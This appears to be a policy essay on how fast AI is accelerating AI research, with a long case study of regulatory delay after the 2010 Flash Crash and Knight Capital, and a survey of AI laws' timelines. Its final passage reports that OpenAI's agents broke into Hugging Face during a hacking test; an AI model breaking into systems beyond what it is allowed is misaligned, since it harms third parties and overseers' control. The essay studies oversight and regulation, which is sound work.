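In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much AI sped up their own work. The average answer in October 2026 was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, and had reason to. Its randomised trial of early 2025 tools had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was speeding them up.

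That result is now old, and METR has struggled to update it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost many of the people whom AI helps most. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Surveys are easier to run, but in May 2026 METR (2026) criticised the small sample, framing and coarse answer options of a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report.

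Even if accurate, a figure of 12 would apply only to the part of research that people do. Suppose one cycle of research takes 24 days. Researchers spend 12 days choosing an idea, writing the code and studying the results, and the training runs take the other 12. If AI makes the researchers 12 times as fast, their part takes one day, but the training runs still take 12. The cycle now takes 13 days, so the team completes about 1.85 times as many cycles in a year. Even if the researchers' part took no time, the training runs would limit the team to twice as many cycles, an example of Amdahl's law.

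While a run finishes, real teams can start another one if they have spare chips, or spend the time designing smaller and better-chosen experiments. Labour then partly substitutes for computing power, so the limit of 2 becomes less strict. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model of this kind. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Researchers who worked 12 times as fast would make discoveries about 3.5 times as fast.

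Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses the model to work backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Models improve through better methods and larger training runs, and AI assistance speeds up only the methods. If each source normally supplies one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from methods, because larger runs still supply only one. With other plausible proportions, methods need to improve about 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Squaring that range shows that researchers would need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that after several months of it they would need to work about 10 times as fast.

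Anthropic's staff could therefore be right about the 12 even if their company's models improve only twice as fast. The closeness of 10 and 12 is weak evidence for either number, since one depends on a chain of assumptions and the other on quick guesses. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

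Counting code can mislead for the same reason. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from how much code they produce. One reader of his post noted that if half the working time originally went to tasks other than coding, and those tasks could not go any faster, AI could at most double the amount of useful code. A much larger rise would mean that the other tasks had also sped up or that people were producing code they would not previously have thought worth writing.

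### Other developers and less tidy tasks

AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but in October 2026 the company reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

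A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported on 29 November. He meant AI that helps to build its successors, a much looser sense than Anthropic's. His remark does not necessarily contradict the October report. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing more and more of the work while the index stays on its earlier trend. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and Google's measurement is evidence against the idea that any company whose AI writes most of its code will progress twice as fast.

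Most of OpenAI's figures describe activity. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company also cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its counts of code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. In November OpenAI added its own version of the capabilities index, the only one of these figures that measures how good the models are. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads, 26% in August, has the same limitation as the counts, because it could double without any change in the pace of progress.

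METR's next publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested publicly available models. It updated METR's best-known measure, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. On the original set of tasks, the length that models could complete doubled every four months. The new set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement.

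*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, especially on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who co-wrote the "normal technology" argument, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. METR's factor of 2 for Anthropic comes mainly from checkable tasks, so it probably overstates how fast models are getting better at deciding which research to do.

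### Whether research will keep accelerating

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. The case for further acceleration is that the gains compound from one model to the next. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's automation figures to project that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

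Recent forecasts have been too low. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. These underestimates are a reason to take the projections seriously, though the projections assume that a recent trend will continue, and diminishing returns could slow it.

Suppose that, before AI helped much, a company had to expand its research labour by 60% a year to keep progress steady, because each improvement was harder to find than the last. If AI doubles the pace of progress, improvements become harder to find twice as quickly, so research labour must grow by a factor of 2.56 (1.6 × 1.6) each year. Hiring still supplies a factor of 1.6, so AI's contribution must also grow by a factor of 1.6 each year just to hold the acceleration factor at 2. Progress speeds up further only if AI's contribution grows faster than that, and it slows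 if the contribution grows more slowly.

The contribution can grow much faster for a while, as it has at OpenAI, where the amount of agent work for each human workday rose by more than 80% in the three months to November. But the hundredth agent is unlikely to be as useful as the first, and each one costs money to run. According to dprkay's reading of OpenAI's published chart, a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

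The supply of chips is another constraint, because agents, experiments and full-size training runs all compete for them. Companies can buy more chips with the revenue from better models. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 when he wrote. But new chips and data centres take much longer to build than software, so this money eases the constraint only slowly.

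Greater autonomy in research could matter more than money or chips. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon contribute significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, which it cannot yet do. Agents that only did the same work faster would not help much, because the training runs in the 24-day example would still take 12 days. Agents would have to learn more from each run, by choosing better experiments and abandoning bad ideas before running them. That takes the kind of judgement that models did badly on in METR's November tests. On this evidence, some further acceleration is likely over the next year, but runaway acceleration depends on an ability that models have not yet shown.

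### Measurements that would settle the question

The rival explanations of Anthropic's acceleration lead to different predictions. If Anthropic accelerated because it adopted large-scale training for reasoning late, its scores should keep rising at about the new rate, and OpenAI, which made the change in 2024, should not accelerate again. If AI assistance is the main cause, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should speed up as their models reach a similar level, and Anthropic's acceleration factor should keep rising as Claude takes over more of the work. The steady trend in Google's index up to October favours the first explanation. Scores for a few more models from each company, measured on the same scale, would provide much stronger evidence.

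To improve the scale, evaluators would have to choose the benchmarks before the models exist and keep some of them secret, so that developers could not train for them. They would need tasks too hard for any current model and more tasks that require judgement. They would also have to date each model from its first wide use inside the company, because a count based on public releases leaves out unreleased models that are already helping to build their successors.

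A developer could separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs by using its newest methods every few months to train a model to the same level of ability, and recording how much computing power this takes. If the computing power needed starts falling twice as fast as before, methods are improving twice as fast. METR saw estimates of this sort of progress at Anthropic but could not publish them.

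A randomized experiment would give the best evidence of how much AI itself speeds up research. A company could randomly assign half its research projects to use its best internal model and the other half to use a model from a year earlier, then compare how much each group's discoveries improve the next model. METR's trouble recruiting developers suggests that teams given the older model would object, and a company racing its competitors will not want to hold back half its projects. It might accept a milder version in which some teams get each new model a few months before the others.

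The time needed to make any such measurement is part of the lag before institutions respond. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up in October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. By then, at 1.9 times the earlier pace, the models had made as much progress as would previously have taken about two years.

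## How long securities regulators took to respond to algorithmic trading

Share prices collapsed publicly on 6 May 2010, so securities regulators did not need months to notice a change, as METR did. Almost all of the delay in their response came afterwards, while they worked out what had happened, wrote rules and waited for firms to build the systems to comply. This took between five weeks and more than ten years, depending on the rule.

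### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Investors were already worried that day about Greece's debts, among other things. Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chair, told the Senate two weeks later that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had fallen by about 1.5% by 2 p.m. in New York.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Each contract was worth about $50,000. Buyers had been pulling out for hours. Standing offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation.

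At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it held. According to the joint report that SEC and CFTC staff published in September 2010, the program was set to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, done partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, had taken the company more than five hours.

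A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume can sell faster even when demand hasn't risen. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000 a minute, it sells 5,400, although no new investor wants to keep them. Something like this happened on 6 May. High-frequency traders bought from the program at first, but they never hold much for long, and soon they were selling to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

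By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price had fallen about 5% in five minutes. At that moment the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

Shares had fallen along with the futures, because traders who profit from price gaps between the two markets were buying cheap futures and selling shares. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to rise. Berman's colleagues spent the summer interviewing the firms that normally stand ready to buy. Prices had moved so fast that these firms suspected faulty data and cut back their trading or stopped altogether. They could not trade safely on wrong data, and they were not sure they wanted to trade even if the data were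 right. Shares in Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman found it hard to believe that the whole market could not come up with $25 million to buy them at the 23% discount.

Once the real buyers had gone, some orders were matched with stub quotes. SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the securities industry, describes these as placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. Firms entered them because they had a duty to quote a price, but did not intend to trade at them. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many came from small investors who had left instructions to sell if a price fell too far. By 3:08, most prices were back near their earlier levels, and after the market closed the exchanges cancelled the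 most extreme trades.

### Where the accounts agree, and who disputed them

The academic study closest to the official account is *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. They had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, with an identifier for each of more than 15,000 accounts. They picked out traders who bought and sold all day while keeping small holdings, and classed the 16 most active of them as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

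Both accounts attribute the crash in futures to a sale too large for the traders who normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers to absorb. Those traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts during the four days, while the mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000. Both accounts also conclude that high-frequency traders did not start the collapse, although Kirilenko and colleagues confirm that these traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell further.

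Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the fast traders behaved unusually. They measured, second by second, how traders' holdings moved with prices on the three ordinary days, and checked whether the relationship changed during the fall. It changed for the market makers, but they found little evidence that it changed for the high-frequency traders. A supervisor watching for a program that departed from its normal pattern would probably have found nothing wrong with the fastest traders, because their ordinary way of trading was enough to do harm in a market without buyers.

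The agreement between the two accounts is weaker support than it looks, because the official report relied partly on a first draft of this study, and all four of the study's authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Waddell & Reed denied that its order had disrupted the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes the company as saying that it accounted for only about 1% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day. But daily volume counts a contract each time someone resells it, so it is a poor measure of how many contracts traders were willing to keep. The order was very large relative to the offers to buy that remained by mid-afternoon.

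A better objection is that the program sold more than half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering. Berman replied that the order did its damage indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved, which took several minutes. Nanex, a company that sells market data, also argued that the program had only waited for buyers and never sold at whatever price they offered. Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half of its orders were of the kind that sell at whatever price buyers offer. In *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, they proposed a further cause. They found signs that trading between the futures and share markets had broken down, which would have left the seller dependent on the few buyers in the futures market.

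Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded as soon as the report came out that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). That judgement has held up better than the narrower explanations. In April 2015 the US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) noted that the announcement did not mention the 75,000 contracts. The contracts and the alleged manipulation could both have contributed, but nobody who wrote rules in 2010 knew about the manipulation claim.

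### The responses and their dates

The SEC was asking about high-frequency trading before the flash crash of 6 May 2010. In January 2010 its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* invited comments on whether the market needed new rules. Comments closed on 21 April, 15 days before the crash.

According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, staff of the two agencies published preliminary findings on 18 May and a full explanation on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, and their joint advisory committee made its recommendations in February 2011. Rule-making had already begun. The table shows the time from 6 May 2010 to the date when each rule took effect or when firms had to comply with its main requirements.

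| Response | Formal decision | In force | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts in single stocks after a 10% move within five minutes | SEC approval, 10 June 2010 | June 2010 | about 5 weeks |
| Ban on stub quotes | SEC approval, 8 November 2010 | 6 December 2010 | 214 days |
| Market Access Rule: brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange | SEC adoption, 3 November 2010 | 14 July 2011 | 434 days |
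| Price bands: no trades in a stock too far from its recent price | SEC approval, 31 May 2012 | from 8 April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
| Regulation SCI: exchanges must test, protect and back up their computer systems | SEC adoption, 19 November 2014 | 3 November 2015 | 5 years 6 months |
| MiFID II: European rules that include duties for firms using trading algorithms | EU adoption, 15 May 2014 | 3 January 2018 | 7 years 8 months |
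| CFTC risk principles, in place of Regulation AT (proposed 2015, dropped 2020) | CFTC adoption, 8 December 2020 | January 2021 | 10 years 8 months |

Some of these figures understate how long regulators took, and others overstate it. The SEC had proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, to stop brokers from letting customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, so the rule was well advanced when the crash came. Regulation SCI responded mainly to later breakdowns. In 2012 the exchange operator BATS had to abandon the sale of its own shares on its own exchange, and Nasdaq's systems mishandled Facebook's first day of trading. The SEC adopted the rule about two and a half years after those failures. MiFID II was a general reform of European investment law that covered algorithmic trading among other subjects.

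The delay is even longer if it is measured from the spread of automated trading. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched the electronic E-mini in 1997, and high-frequency trading already accounted for a large share of US trading by 2010, so even the quickest response came years late by this measure. The five-week figure counts only from a failure that everybody had seen.

Germany had its own law on high-frequency trading in force by May 2013, more than four years before the European rules in MiFID II applied. MiFID II went further in some respects. *Hard Law and Soft Law Regulations of Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management* (Buczynski, Steffek and colleagues, 2023) calls MiFID II the first regulation to define best practices for overseeing algorithms, including kill switches, which let a firm stop a malfunctioning program at once. The rules cover both programs that choose investments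 and those that carry out trades.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. By then the Market Access Rule had applied to the firm for more than a year.

The SEC's order of October 2013 traces the loss to a routine software update. To prepare for a new New York Stock Exchange service for small investors' orders, Knight's engineers rewrote part of the program that sent orders to exchanges. Their new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg broke a customer's large order into small ones and sent them out until the large order was complete. In 2005 engineers had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so if anyone switched Power Peg on again, it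 would keep sending orders even after the large order was complete.

In late July a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight computers that needed it, and nobody checked the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, orders for the new service reached that computer and switched on Power Peg, which continuously sent small orders to the exchanges. Before the opening, one of Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error that referred to Power Peg, but the company did not treat such messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

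Engineers first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven computers where it was working properly, which caused those computers to run the old function too. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks and was left with several billion dollars of unwanted holdings. Within days it had to give a group of investors most of the company in return for $400 million.

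The Market Access Rule requires a broker to have automatic controls that reject orders once it reaches a preset financial limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but had not connected the limit to any program that could block orders. A working connection would have stopped the loss at a tiny fraction of its final size.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, 441 days after the failure. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably gave the firm little extra reason to be careful. The case was probably most useful to other brokers, who could now read which controls the SEC had found inadequate.

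Knight might well have failed in the same way even if the SEC had written the rule a year sooner. The delay that mattered was inside the company, between adopting a limit on paper and making a computer enforce it, and the SEC learned of this gap only after Knight had lost the money. Seven months later, the SEC proposed Regulation SCI, which applies to exchanges and similar central systems but not to brokers such as Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

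### Why some rules took weeks and others a decade

The SEC could move quickly on trading halts because it did not need Congress to act. The exchanges, as self-regulatory organisations, could write the rules, and the SEC already had the power to approve them. The heads of the main exchanges met Schapiro on 10 May, four days after the crash, and agreed on the outline of a plan. They filed their proposals on 18 May, and the SEC approved them 23 days later.

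The SEC approved the halts 16 weeks before its staff could explain the crash, but they would have been just as useful if a software fault or a fraud had caused it. Berman acknowledged that halts and price bands treat a symptom. Rules aimed at causes had to wait until the staff knew what had happened, and he said that collecting the share-trading records into one database alone took three months, because every exchange kept them differently. The CFTC, whose E-mini data came from a single exchange, had assembled them within a few weeks.

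The industry wanted these rules, which helped. Some trading firms had lost money on absurd trades, and others had seen profitable ones cancelled. The FIA's group for firms that trade with their own money welcomed the official report as a factual basis for making markets safer (FIA, 2010). Berman said that by October 2010 the industry generally agreed on some form of price bands.

Price bands still took nearly three years to introduce, despite the agreement. The exchanges filed a joint plan 11 months after the crash, the SEC took nearly 14 more to approve it, and firms then had 10 months to prepare. A halt can be a simple instruction to stop trading, but price bands require every trading venue to use the same constantly changing limits for thousands of securities. The venues had to agree on how wide the bands should be, who would calculate them, and what would happen when a price stayed at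 the edge of its band. They then had to change their systems without causing a new failure.

Building the systems took even longer in Europe. The European Commission proposed MiFID II in October 2011, and governments and the European Parliament adopted it two and a half years later. It applied only after another three and a half years and more, because officials had to write detailed technical standards and each country had to put the directive into national law. In 2016 the EU postponed the start by a year because its markets authority still had to build a system to collect data from about 300 trading venues on some 15 million financial instruments. Almost half of the time from the crash to a working rule came after lawmakers had adopted the directive.

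The CFTC had none of the SEC's advantages in regulating trading algorithms. Many of the firms it wanted to regulate traded with their own money and were not registered with it, so it first had to find a legal basis for supervising them. It also had little time, because in July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act gave it a large new market to regulate, swaps (a type of financial contract), with dozens of rules to write. It published its first general questions on automated trading, the *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, in September 2013, more than three years after the crash.

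The CFTC published its full proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT, that December. It proposed risk controls and other safeguards for automated trading on all US futures exchanges. The rule would have required more firms to register, test their algorithms and keep controls that could stop bad orders. Most of this drew only ordinary complaints about cost. The industry united against the rule because of a requirement concerning source code, the text programmers write to tell a computer how to carry out a trading strategy.

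Regulation AT would have required trading firms to keep their source code on file and let the CFTC and the Department of Justice inspect it without a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court. Firms did not trust the government to keep the code safe, and a rival who saw it could copy their strategy or trade against it. The CFTC's revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), covered fewer firms and required the agency's staff to obtain either a subpoena or a special demand approved by the commissioners. The dispute continued because the special demand still bypassed the subpoena process. *Potential Regulation Of Algorithmic Trading* (2019), a note from the law firm Mayer Brown, still singled out access to source code when describing the CFTC's proposals.

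The delay then became political. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who had voted against the revised proposal, took over the CFTC in January 2017 and never brought it to a final vote. In June 2020, under his successor, the CFTC withdrew the proposal and proposed three principles instead. These require exchanges to have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, put all electronic orders through risk controls, and tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. The principles leave the details to each exchange and do not demand source code.

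In 2016 the SEC approved a comparable measure by the more familiar route of a rule proposed by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It required people who design trading algorithms to register as securities traders, and covered their names and qualifications but not their code. The rule was much less intrusive than the CFTC's plan, and it came from a body to which the brokers already belonged. Even so, it was approved nearly six years after the 2010 flash crash.

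Courts slowed the agencies, though they did not strike down any of the rules in the table. In July 2011 a federal appeals court threw out an SEC rule on how shareholders nominate directors, because the agency had not properly weighed the rule's economic effects. In September 2012 another court rejected the CFTC's limits on speculative holdings, because the agency had not decided whether the limits were necessary. After such defeats, officials had good reason to spend longer on cost estimates and on answering every serious comment. It is hard to say how many months this added to any one rule, because the caution shows up only as slower drafting.

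### Whether the delay prevented bad rules

Some people defend slow rulemaking, and Regulation AT is their best example. If the CFTC could have imposed its 2015 text within weeks, government offices might have had easy access to the industry's most valuable secrets before anyone had thought hard about how to protect them. That fear was reasonable, since the SEC disclosed in 2017 that hackers had broken into its system for company filings the year before. The long comment period gave firms time to object, and the CFTC had to answer them.

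Early explanations of the crash were also unreliable. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quotes an industry analyst who concluded from the official report that there had been no market manipulation. Regulators who trusted that reading might have written detailed rules for large sell orders and ignored the tactics for which prosecutors later charged Sarao. Years after the crash, Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that its true cause was still not understood. By this argument, regulators who wait at least avoid writing rules for the wrong problem.

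But waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to learn. The SEC did this with the halts. It introduced them as a pilot for the shares in the S&P 500 and extended them that September to about a thousand companies and some funds. Within a few months the halts had stopped trading in about a dozen stocks, and officials could see when they worked badly and what should replace them. The exchanges drew on that experience when they designed the price bands. Collingridge would have approved of a quick rule that was easy to change, and regulators probably learned more from it than they would have from another year of consultation.

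Regulation AT shows the opposite. The CFTC did not vote on the proposal for more than three years after January 2017, and it could have adopted most of the content of the replacement principles as early as 2013. It could have adopted those principles as a first step and dealt with the dispute over source code separately. The agency had a reasonable basis for thinking the gap was less dangerous than it looked, because exchanges and trading firms had introduced many of the controls voluntarily. But those controls were uneven, and the Knight case in the share market had already shown that a limit gives little protection if nobody makes sure it works.

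The danger persisted in the meantime. On 15 October 2014, prices in the US government bond market, one of the most heavily traded in the world, swung violently within minutes with no obvious news to explain it. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal". The absence of a general disaster in the futures markets while the CFTC deliberated is weak evidence that deliberating was wise, since a rare event can easily fail to happen in any given ten years.

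The technology may also change before a slowly written rule takes effect. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, argue that existing requirements became obsolete for trading programs that learn from data only a few years after MiFID II came into force. Buczynski and colleagues, by contrast, consider the European rules' coverage of investment-decision algorithms arguably ahead of its time. Both views can be right about different parts of the law. A kill switch stops a program however it was designed, but a test before launch gives less assurance about a program that will keep changing.

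The markets could withstand much of this delay because the exchanges canceled the worst trades of 6 May and Knight's losses, though permanent, fell mainly on its own shareholders.

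## How quickly AI law can act

If officials respond late to a dangerous AI model, its developer may already have used it to help build the next one, so they cannot undo the damage as the exchanges did by cancelling trades. When AI progress is accelerating, more development also takes place during a delay of the same length.

### What an 18-month delay costs

Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would not take effect for 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). If the acceleration factor stays at 2, AI would advance as much in those 18 months as it would have in three years at the old rate.

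The cost is higher if the factor keeps rising. Suppose it starts at 2 and doubles every year, so that after *t* years it is 2 × 2^*t*. Adding up the progress over the whole lag means taking the integral of that expression from 0 to 1.5:

2 × (2^1.5 − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 5.3 years.

The table repeats both sums for factors of 1.3 and 3, neither of which would have surprised METR.

| Factor at the start of the 18 months | Progress if the factor stays constant | Progress if the factor doubles every year |
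|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.95 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 3 | 4.5 years | 7.9 years |

If the factor rises, the most progress happens at the end of the delay. Of the 5.3 years of progress in the middle row, 1.2 come in the first six months, 1.7 in the next six and 2.4 in the last six. Bringing the start date forward from 18 months to 12 would shorten the delay by a third but cut the progress made during it by 45%.

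A government that wanted to respond before AI made a year's worth of progress at the old rate would have six months if the factor stayed at 2, four months if it stayed at 3, and about five months if it started at 2 and doubled every year.

These figures are illustrations. METR's data don't establish that the factor will double every year, and over longer periods the result depends mostly on that assumption. It implies that 20 years' worth of progress would happen during a three-year lag, which the supply of chips would probably prevent. The figures also measure progress on benchmarks, and risk may not grow at the same rate. Three years' worth of progress might add no serious danger, or it might enable models to break into well-defended computer networks without help.

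### Who could order what

Laws and bills on frontier AI differ widely in the powers they give officials, and some of the strongest exist only in drafts.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What officials can or could do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can test a model, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, or have the model withdrawn from the EU market |
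| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to halt a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, again with no power to halt a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
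| MONITOR Act | Bill in the Senate | Developers would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law; most other powers would start after 18 months |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties of model developers began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. If a new law took as long and the acceleration factor stayed at 2, AI would make ten and a half years' worth of progress, measured at the unaccelerated pace, before the law could be enforced.

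Start dates can also slip after a law has passed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as programs that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, much as unfinished data systems had delayed MiFID II. The proposal did not change when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models would begin.

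Those powers are poorly suited to AI-accelerated research. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A developer that uses its best model only internally, to build successors, could argue that the Act does not yet apply. The Commission's strongest sanction, withdrawal from the European market, would also have little effect on a model that was never on sale there.

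In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. A year later he signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which relies mainly on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. It took effect 94 days later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. It will take effect more than 18 months after the legislature's vote, so the SAFE AI Act's timetable looks fairly ordinary.

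The states acted while the federal government was trying to remove what it saw as obstacles to AI innovation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has since joined them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' emphasis on openness, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to start with transparency, but neither California's nor New York's law gives officials the power to stop a model, even if a published framework reveals that it is dangerous.

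All three federal proposals would fill that gap. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent organisations to examine models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before developers deploy them, even internally. It is the first of these bills to address the speed of research directly. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, could require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set limits and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research this way.

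Congress has written these bills unusually quickly. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after a 269-page discussion draft that contained its main provisions, according to the post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Passing bills has taken longer. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined her, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties.

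If Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act in early December 2026, most of its measures would have started in June 2028, three months after the date by which OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher. If Congress takes another year to pass it, they would start two and a half years after December 2026. With AI development running at twice its earlier speed, that delay would allow five years' worth of progress.

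A rule may not work on the day it takes effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a compulsory check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. If CAISI has too few staff to examine every frontier model, it will have to delay safe models or let some be released unexamined.

The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act avoids much of this delay. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes it as a targeted power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Giving officials this power first is sensible, because a halt needs much less preparation than a full set of safety standards. But the commerce secretary would need information to use it well. If the evaluators inside the companies are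 among the measures that start later, the secretary could go 18 months without a reliable way to learn that a model needed to be halted.

### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. The public knew about it by 23 July, which makes that date a conservative starting point for measuring the official response.

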